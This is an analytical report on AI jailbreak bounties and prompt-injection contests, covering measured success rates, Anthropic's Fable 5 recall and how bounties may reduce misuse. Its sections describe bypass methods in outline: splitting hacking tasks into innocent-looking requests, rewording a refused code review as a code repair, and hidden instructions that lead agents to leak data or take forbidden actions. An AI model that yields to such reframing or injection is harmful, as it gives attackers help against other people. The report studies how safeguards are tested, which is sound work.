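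Some of these problems make a system look stronger than it is, but a test can also make it look weaker. In the demo, an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week. On a live product, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

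### Later tests that found no universal jailbreak

The same calculation helps compare later null results. SecurityWeek reported that a bounty held before Claude Fable 5 launched ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes a smaller test of Fable 5.1 by Trajectory Labs, which it hired to attack the model's safeguards against hacking.

| Test | Hours without a universal jailbreak | 95% upper bound on the rate |
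|---|---|---|
| Private bounty on the prototype classifiers | 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Bounty before the launch of Fable 5 | 1,000 | One per 333 hours |
| Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1 | 74 | One per 25 hours |

The table shows how much each test could have detected. It doesn't rank the models, because the systems and subjects differed. Taken alone, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak would be weak evidence of robustness, because a system that yielded one every 25 hours on average could have gone that long without one.

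Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, its testers split a hacking task into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never told Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Six of those ten attempts produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got a working attack with the help of a weaker AI model. The weaker model assembled three of these attacks from material that Fable 5.1 had supplied. For the fourth, it wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

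None of these approaches was a universal jailbreak, since each was specific to its task and took a lot of manual work. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little capability, but it does not report testing this. The simplest test would be to give the same testers only a weaker model and see whether they still succeed.

Automated attackers allow more direct comparisons between models because each model can face the same attacker. Anthropic's attacker gets 400 turns to complete a hacking task and can go back and try again when the safeguards block it. SC Media reported that it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic said most of the tasks were simple, so the rates don't show how often a skilled criminal would succeed at a serious intrusion.

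### The 2025 contest on hijacked agents

Anthropic's early bounties produced very few successes, which makes small differences in robustness hard to detect. Contests on AI agents have produced far more successes. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeding more than 62,000 times.

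The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a rule the agent should not break. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun. Entrants could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. They didn't know which model they were attacking. An AI judge scored each attempt, and human experts could review the result if an entrant appealed.

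| What the agent did wrong | Success rate of direct attacks | Success rate of hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden instructions worked almost five times as often as direct attacks. This supports OpenAI's and Google's decisions to pay for prompt injections, since these succeed more often and are more dangerous to other people. But the scenarios and attackers may have differed between the two kinds of attack, which could explain some of the gap.

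The contest's overall success rate was 12.7% of user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Dividing the 62,000 successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. A developer could report either number for the same results, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

Every model also failed at least once on every behaviour the contest tested. This is partly a consequence of the contest's size. The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 combinations, each of which would have received about 1,860 attempts if entrants had spread their effort evenly. An attack that worked 0.19% of the time would have had about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in that many independent attempts. The finding shows that no model was immune, but it can't be used to tell a fairly robust model from a very weak one.

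To compare the models better, the organisers later selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly all behaviours for most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses.

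More capable models were not consistently more robust. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but did not resist attacks proportionally better. This is evidence against the hope that robustness will improve by itself as models get better at other things. The contest's raw success rates are less reliable for comparing models. OpenAI's o3, for instance, joined late, which may have inflated its rate.

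### The prompt injection bounty of 2026

Recent Claude models resist almost all of the 2025 attacks, so Anthropic stopped using those attacks as its main test of prompt injection. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June 2026, describes a new one-week bounty with Gray Swan. Experts attacked a set of models, again without knowing which ones, in 11 new scenarios that covered coding, operating a computer through its screen and controls, and using other tools.

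| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | 99.9% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the success rates, assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success. The highest success rate for any model in the bounty was 14.29%.

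The bounty's results can be used to rank the models in those 11 scenarios, because the experts attacked them all in the same week under the same rules. The main difference in treatment probably put Claude at a disadvantage. Anthropic switched off the extra protections that its products use against prompt injection, while other companies' models ran in their normal configuration, which may have included similar protections. A customer comparing finished products would need a test with every company's protections switched on.

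The rules also affect what the percentages mean, because each expert could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model. If one expert succeeds on the first attempt and has to stop, while another fails 100 times, the success rate is about 1%, even though half of the experts succeeded. The rate therefore gives the least weight to the best attackers, whom a developer should worry about most. Publishing the share of experts who beat each model would help.

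### When the same models rank differently

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied in the bounty but differed widely in other tests by Anthropic. One used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier models. Shade succeeded in 0.31% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. When the models controlled a web browser, which the bounty did not cover, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the browser rates to zero for Sonnet 5 and 0.08% for Opus 4.8.

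Anthropic explains in its later system card for Fable 5.1 that testers first developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which is likely one reason for the gap. Opus 4.8, the close successor to Opus 4.7, may have inherited some of its weaknesses. Sonnet 5 might do worse if testers spent as long developing attacks against it.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark is designed to avoid this problem. It contains 1,804 attacks from public contests, and Anthropic reports results only for models that entrants had not targeted, because attackers tailor attacks to a particular model. Across 37 scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Claude Opus 5. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, the rate was 9.2%, and most others fell between 24% and 53%.

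This comparison is fairer, but it measures how well models resist attacks that people wrote for other models. An attacker who targets Fable 5.1 specifically could do better. The results for Fable 5.1 can also partly reflect Opus 4.8's behavior, because some requests go to Opus 4.8 when a classifier blocks them. This happened in 23% of the benchmark's runs.

In another coding test, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, many times its rate against the less capable Sonnet 5. However, 95% of the requests were handed over to Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% rate is still the relevant one for users, since their requests would go to Opus 4.8 too, but it shouldn't count as evidence that Fable 5.1 is easy to hijack.

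Rankings can also change within months. Gray Swan published results for newer models on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. Gemini 4 Argon was the least likely to be hijacked, at 2.3%, while the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that these rates cover 15 different attacks, and puts the Claude models close behind Google's. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fable 5.1 had a lower rate in September than Gemini 4 Argon had here, but the two tests may have used different attacks and scenarios, so this does not show that Fable 5.1 would beat it.

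### Are the models stronger or the attackers weaker?

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants in the company's first contest, in September 2024, could jailbreak some openly available Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Fredrikson said developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

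Fredrikson said that attacks on agents take more skill, so fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. Gray Swan has had to work hard to keep its community of about 15,000 people engaged. A falling success rate is therefore harder to interpret, since it could mean that models have improved, that the best attackers have left, or that the scenarios have become more difficult to work with.

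The $300,000 contest that opened on 20 October 2026 has the same problem. Its large prizes may bring skilled people back, as Google's higher rewards seem to have done for its most sensitive products, and success rates could then rise even if the models are more robust than before. Kahn wrote about the contest at its launch, before there were results to compare.

Organisers can partly separate these explanations by including an older model in each new contest. If attackers beat the old model as often as they did last time, they are probably about as skilled, and a lower success rate against the new model more likely reflects better safeguards. The 2026 bounty included both Sonnet 4.6 and its successor, which allowed this comparison within a single week. Over longer periods, the comparison may become less reliable as attackers become familiar with the old model.

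### 0DIN's count of old jailbreaks

0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying jailbreaks, uses a different measure. When a company releases a model, 0DIN tries its entire catalogue of known jailbreaks and counts how many still work. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives the results for three Claude models:

- 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7.
- 91 worked on Claude Opus 4.8.
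- 11 worked on Claude Fable 5.

The number of successes fell by 30% between the first two models, from 130 to 91, and by 88% between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, from 91 to 11. However, Hall treats 11 as a minimum because 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 early when Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026. The first fall is better evidence of a trend because 0DIN's tests of those models weren't interrupted, but that comparison still depends on 0DIN having used the same catalogue both times. Hall gives only the number of successes, so readers can't calculate what share of the catalogue worked.

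0DIN sells security testing, and Hall's article recommends its scanner to readers. The company benefits if customers believe that new models still have weaknesses that only systematic testing reveals. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and Hall credits Anthropic with a real improvement. But outsiders can't check the counts without the list of attacks and 0DIN's criteria for success.

The measure is most useful for estimating what an unskilled attacker could do by copying existing techniques. It is much less informative about attackers who can invent new ones. The count may also fall sharply just because developers have trained their classifiers on known jailbreaks. A bounty instead tests participants' ability to find something the developer has not already blocked.

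0DIN's count also doesn't show how much each jailbreak unlocks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) starts with harmful requests instead, testing four types of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 requests in ten categories. Three AI judges voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall averages suggested.

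An average can hide a weakness in one category, and attackers can choose that category. If a model resists 99% of attacks overall but only 80% in one category, an attacker interested in that category can expect about one attempt in five to succeed. A count of jailbreaks can also hide how serious they are, since 11 working jailbreaks might unlock only a few mildly harmful requests, or one of them might unlock a whole class of dangerous ones.

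## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, on 9 June 2026, after a bounty in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported, the severity of which was disputed. Anthropic withdrew the model from every customer until 1 July.

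Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The model is unusually good at hacking, so Fable 5's safety depended heavily on the classifiers that diverted hacking requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

### The bounty before launch

Anthropic ran the bounty with Gray Swan. For this and other tests of the safeguards, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attacks, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would reflect the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. Bounty entrants could write the model's standing instructions, give it extra tools and use other AI models, as long as the model under test did the key intellectual work.

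Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), put the effort at over 1,000 hours. But according to Anthropic's system card, that figure comes from a public competition in which people attacked Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had trained a separate screening probe for Opus 4.8. By 5 June, entrants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took "on the order of" 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task, but no universal jailbreak.

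Entrants attacked Fable 5 itself only in a smaller private competition. None of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic does not report how many hours they spent. If each submission took as long as an average public attempt, about 36 seconds, the total would be about 20 hours, though private entrants may have worked more slowly. The upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 333 hours therefore applies to the protected Opus 4.8, and to Fable 5 only as far as the two systems behave alike.

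Anthropic acknowledged other limits. Entrants couldn't connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back a step after being blocked. The private competition was also short, and its identity checks reduced the number of entrants. It was so difficult that Anthropic continued it as work paid by the hour to keep people engaged.

Several outside organisations tested the safeguards too.

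| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions about hacking, later extended to some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack to the launch version | An exploit for a Firefox flaw, plus jailbreaks for several simpler tasks |
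| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success in creating ransomware |

The institute could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack, but it was still working on its method when Fable 5 launched. It cautioned against using the time and effort it had spent to compare Fable 5 with other models. Even so, its specialists got further in a few days than the private entrants had. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a much weaker claim than saying nobody could get past them.

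Another tester, ALICE, couldn't complete any of the attacks but found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently. These requests had both defensive and offensive uses, like the ones Amazon's researchers later exploited.

### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the release, Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what appeared to be Fable 5's answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny said the method used several AI agents. Pliny also published what were allegedly the model's standing instructions.

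According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which does not disable the classifiers because they run separately from the model. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

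Part of this disagreement is over the word "jailbreak." It usually means getting past a refusal, but Anthropic reserved it for methods that also defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon. The more important question is whether the answers were dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying they weren't, but the screenshots the finder posted can't prove that they were. To settle this, an outside expert would have to read the full answers and confirm which model wrote them.

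### Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers worked separately and found something different. The best public description of their findings is in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the researchers' paper privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

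The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses in other people's software.

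Some accounts conflate the two claims. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, for example, attributes the government's alarm to reports from Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher". Anthropic and the sources who spoke to Axios trace the government's action to Amazon's report alone. Officials may have known about Pliny's posts too, but evidence about one claim has little bearing on the other. Anthropic denied that Pliny had defeated its classifiers, but confirmed that Amazon's technique worked and trained a new classifier to stop it.

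### The government's order

According to its own sources, Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what happened after Amazon's report, mostly from unnamed sources:

- On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about the bypass. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House.
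- Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- At 1 p.m., the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An Anthropic source said the caller cited a national security threat but gave no details.
- At 5:21 p.m., by Anthropic's account, the written directive arrived.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

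### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and had uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic said that recalling models over findings like this would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new ones.

Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the company left out of its first statement. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the far less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

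These tests are good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. They don't show what the same technique would have produced on harder code, which matters because the model's advantage depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of known flaws from a description, and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. But at building working exploits for flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it didn't describe any test of whether the technique could be extended to expose them.

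That gap helps explain why the comparison with other models did not persuade officials. One official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. If the worry is about the capabilities that the safeguards restrict, a flaw in those safeguards matters more in Fable 5 than in Opus 4.8, even when both models give the same answer.

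A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of being "overly confident". The source said the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access instead of dismissing the report as isolated. Whether this is fair depends partly on how long Anthropic had known about the technique, and Kahn reports that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted the company. Anthropic had some warning on Friday morning that officials wanted the model withdrawn, but it says the government gave it only verbal evidence, which is a poor basis for designing a fix.

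Moussouris argued that there was no flaw to fix. Defenders find bugs, repair them and test the repairs every day, and she called this the most valuable thing a model can do for defensive security. Her point about the value of the work is convincing, but her claim that this was "not a guardrail bypass" is less so, because Fable 5 refused a task and then did much the same work when it was described differently. The researchers got past a safeguard, though it may have been blocking something harmless. Anthropic described the behaviour as a borderline case that fell within its safety margin.

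About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models of this class are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's Firefox results suggest that this claim is wrong about exploiting them. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures show what they thought of the policy but are not evidence of what the bypass could do.

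An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. The spokesperson did not confirm the report or explain why Amazon had tested Fable 5. The statement also implied that the government had approached Amazon, while Axios' sources said Amazon had contacted the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to want the model to stay on sale.

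### The repair and the return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day with a new classifier. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still got through was not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

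Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the increase in false positives bears out her warning about the effect on defenders. In July she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

The security benefit is less clear. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. An attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same result from the weaker model. The classifier is useful mainly if attackers could have developed the technique to obtain something that only Fable 5 can do, and Anthropic's published tests don't show whether they could.

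Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the export controls. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own specialists considered the safeguards that were in place when it acted to be strong. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said it had worked with the US government to red-team these safeguards before the launch, so officials may already have had test results to weigh against Amazon's report.

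### What the bounty had not settled

The bounty's result is consistent with Amazon's finding. Entrants were looking for ways to make a model carry out attacks, and nobody found a technique that worked for every attack. Amazon found a way to get help with one borderline kind of task. Narrow bypasses were common, as Hall's count of 11 working jailbreaks shows.

The bounty's pass mark determined who got paid, but there was no agreed rule for what should happen after a finding. In the system card, Anthropic promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, but it made no such promise for a narrow one. The government had no published threshold either. Anthropic therefore treated Amazon's report as a minor finding, while officials treated it as grounds for withdrawing the model, and neither side could cite a standard the other had accepted.

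Anthropic acknowledged this problem on 30 June, when it announced work on a severity scale for jailbreaks. A scale alone wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether to judge a bypass by what it had produced or by what it might lead to. They would also have needed to agree on how long the developer has to fix the flaw and who tests the technique. Kahn relays an Axios report that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made relations worse.

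Some critics of the order accepted that the government should have a role. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said restrictions on exporting advanced models might sometimes be justified but called for Congress to set clear rules.

A better bounty might not have changed the outcome, because Amazon's report reached the White House outside any bounty programme. A programme's confidentiality rules bind only its participants, and a reward of a few tens of thousands of dollars means little to a company of Amazon's size. Anthropic already had an email address for jailbreak reports, but a company that can call the White House will use a developer's own channel only if it expects a quick and serious response.

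Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne channel where security researchers can report possible hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Officials should then learn of a serious bypass first from Anthropic, along with its assessment, rather than from a rival or a customer.

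Anthropic does not appear to have published results from the HackerOne channel, so outsiders can't tell whether people use it to report findings they would otherwise have taken to the government or posted on social media.

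## Whether rewards reduce misuse in practice

If Anthropic published results from its HackerOne channel that included hundreds of valid reports, outsiders would know that people were finding and reporting flaws. They still wouldn't know whether Fable 5 had become harder to break, or whether criminals were doing less damage with it.

One of these outcomes can improve without the others. A developer with a busy programme may receive fifty reports but have only one thing to repair, because they all describe the same weakness. Repairing fifty separate weaknesses would make its system stronger, but the people it shuts out may do the same damage with another company's model.

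The published evidence covers the first two outcomes. Google's reward study counted reported flaws, and Anthropic's tests of successive classifiers measured how hard each design was to break. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Gray Swan do not appear to have published measurements of how much harm their bounties and contests prevented. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends that developers study this internally, because the programmes might make a negligible difference.

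### A model of the harm averted

Without a direct measurement, the effect of one bounty report can be estimated from five quantities:

harm averted = *N* × *p* × *b* × *s* × *m*

- *N* is the number of harmful attempts that would use the flaw.
- *p* is the chance that each attempt succeeds.
- *b* is the share of attempts that the repair blocks.
- *s* is the share of blocked users who do not switch to another route.
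- *m* is the chance that the developer would otherwise have missed the flaw.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 attempts would use the flaw and each has a 1% chance of success, so the expected number of harms is ten. A repair that blocks 90% of the attempts would prevent nine of those harms if every blocked user gave up, but only 1.8 if 20% did. If there is also a 50% chance that the developer would have found the flaw without the bounty, the bounty prevents an expected 0.9 harms.

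Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factors with the most room to change matter most. The table shows the result of raising three of them to 100%, one at a time.

| Factor | Value in the example | Harms averted if it were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Share the repair blocks | 90% | 1.0 |
| Share of blocked users who do not switch | 20% | 4.5 |
| Chance the developer would have missed the flaw | 50% | 1.8 |

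Stopping people from switching would make the bounty five times as useful, while perfecting the repair would add almost nothing. The number of attempts has no upper limit, and the estimate of it could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction, which would put the result anywhere from 0.009 to 90. A developer can't directly control the number of attempts, but it can pay for reports of the kinds of flaw that attackers are most likely to use.

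The calculation counts people who switch to another route as doing just as much harm as before, which understates the bounty's benefit if that route is worse. If the 80% who switch succeed only half as often with a weaker AI model, the bounty averts 2.7 harms instead of 0.9. Fixing a jailbreak is therefore most valuable when the alternatives are much less capable.

The factors also depend on one another. When thousands of people share a jailbreak on social media, *N* is large but *m* is small, because the developer will probably see it without a bounty. If one expert finds a jailbreak after months of work, *m* is large, but few attackers may ever discover it. The most valuable reports concern jailbreaks that attackers already share privately.

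### How people misuse deployed models

Threat reports from AI developers give some idea of how often people try to misuse AI and how likely they are to succeed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who added AI to work they were already doing. One scam network, apparently in Cambodia, tried to use it to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers had ChatGPT write messages that were more engaging and sounded less like a non-native speaker. ChatGPT does the same for honest users, so these scammers had little need for a jailbreak.

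Hackers ask AI systems for more dangerous help. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes both a large extortion operation that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. The September 2026 report of the same title, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who attacked 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets in Europe, and broke into at least 14 of them.

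The activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the owner's expense. Other groups also used stolen keys, along with public software for running AI agents that attack computer systems. Anthropic's accounts of these cases centre on stolen access and automation, not on universal jailbreaks, and a bounty for jailbreaks does not stop attackers from using stolen keys. The attacks were familiar ones such as phishing, which AI made cheaper and faster.

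Some misusers reworded their requests. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scoring. When Claude refused to help name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Neither change required a technique that would work across a whole class of forbidden requests.

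These reports probably understate how much people who misuse AI rely on jailbreaks, because they cover only people the companies caught, and someone with an excellent jailbreak may be harder to catch. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Still, the reports suggest that universal jailbreaks matter less for fraud, propaganda and much ordinary hacking than for biological weapons, where the safeguards are stricter.

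The chance of success varies just as widely. The activist got into a third of the targets, compared with 1% in the example. By contrast, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but Anthropic found little sign that real people read them.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used AI to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The team rated each account's risk based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

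That rise doesn't show that bounties failed, because Anthropic's jailbreak bounties in that period mainly concerned biological and other weapons, not hacking. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

### Where blocked users go

Many people who misuse AI already use more than one model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was seeing this more often. In one example, an influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. Someone who already has accounts with several companies can easily switch models.

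*FLARE-AI* found that developers seldom share reports. A user blocked by one company may therefore not need a new technique, because a jailbreak that company has fixed may still work at another.

People blocked by a developer's safeguards can also switch to open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own machines. The original developer can't monitor those copies, ban their users or update their safeguards. Switching is less useful when the open-weight models are less capable. For some tasks the difference is small, as when weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable 5. For others, it may make an attack fail.

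Some attackers care which model they use. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. As part of the effort, it attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but every attempt to reach the model failed. The group would be unlikely to try this hard if it thought any model would meet its needs.

Anthropic found malicious hacking only on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none on Fable or Mythos, which have the strictest safeguards against it. The safeguards may have kept attackers out, but attackers may also have had no reason to use Fable if Opus was good enough. Fable 5 was also available to the public for only about nine weeks of the nine-month period. If attackers who would have used Fable used Opus instead, the safeguards reduced harm only to the extent that Opus was less useful to them.

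The 20% in the example remains a guess, because none of this evidence gives a percentage. The threat reports show only that some people switch and that some value a particular model.

### What the developer would have found anyway

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied how often two people independently find the same flaw. They collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox. In released versions, a second person also reported about 9% of flaws. In versions under development, the share was 4% for Chromium and 12% for Firefox.

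Only 9% of flaws had a second finder, but that figure understates how many would eventually have been found without the bounty hunter's report. Once a flaw is repaired, nobody else can find it, and the average repair in the public versions took 74 to 81 days.

A low rate of rediscovery can also mean that attackers would seldom have found the flaw. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. These tended to be more severe than the flaws that outside hunters reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with about 26% of those reported by outside hunters. Outside hunters also seldom reported flaws in the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often.

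The exploited samples are small and leave out attacks that nobody noticed. The results still show that a count of reports can mislead, because most of the reported flaws may never have been used against anyone. A jailbreak bounty has the same problem if participants look for impressive techniques while people who misuse the system reword requests or steal keys.

Outside hunters and staff reported significantly different types of flaw, which is good evidence that a bounty adds something to internal testing. Whether it does so for jailbreaks depends on how the developer chooses participants, because a company that invites only people trained like its own testers may get much the same findings.

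### Studies of software bounties and attacks

At least a few studies of ordinary software security examine more than the number of flaws found. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) compared flaws bought by iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, two forerunners of 0DIN, with flaws that became public in other ways. It used 2.4 billion alerts from software that monitors networks for known attacks, covering 960 clients of a security company in 2006 and 2007.

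Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws with full data. Flaws from the paid services were not significantly less likely to be exploited overall. Their risk of exploitation in the first week after publication was about 73% lower, but only 39 flaws were exploited that quickly, and the result was significant only at the 10% level. Flaws from the paid services also produced about 28% fewer alerts, a statistically stronger result (*p* < 0.01).

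Fewer early attacks would give defenders time to install repairs. AI developers have an advantage because a repair to a model on their own servers takes effect for every user at once. But the comparison between paid and unpaid flaws was unfair. Security professionals learned of many of the unpaid flaws only because attackers were already using them, so those flaws would have drawn more attacks even if payment had no effect. The team adjusted for each flaw's type and complexity, but that doesn't remove this difference.

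The study's conclusion also changed between versions. In the later journal article, Ransbotham and colleagues reported that paid disclosure did reduce the overall risk of exploitation. Both versions measured attempted attacks, which may or may not have caused damage.

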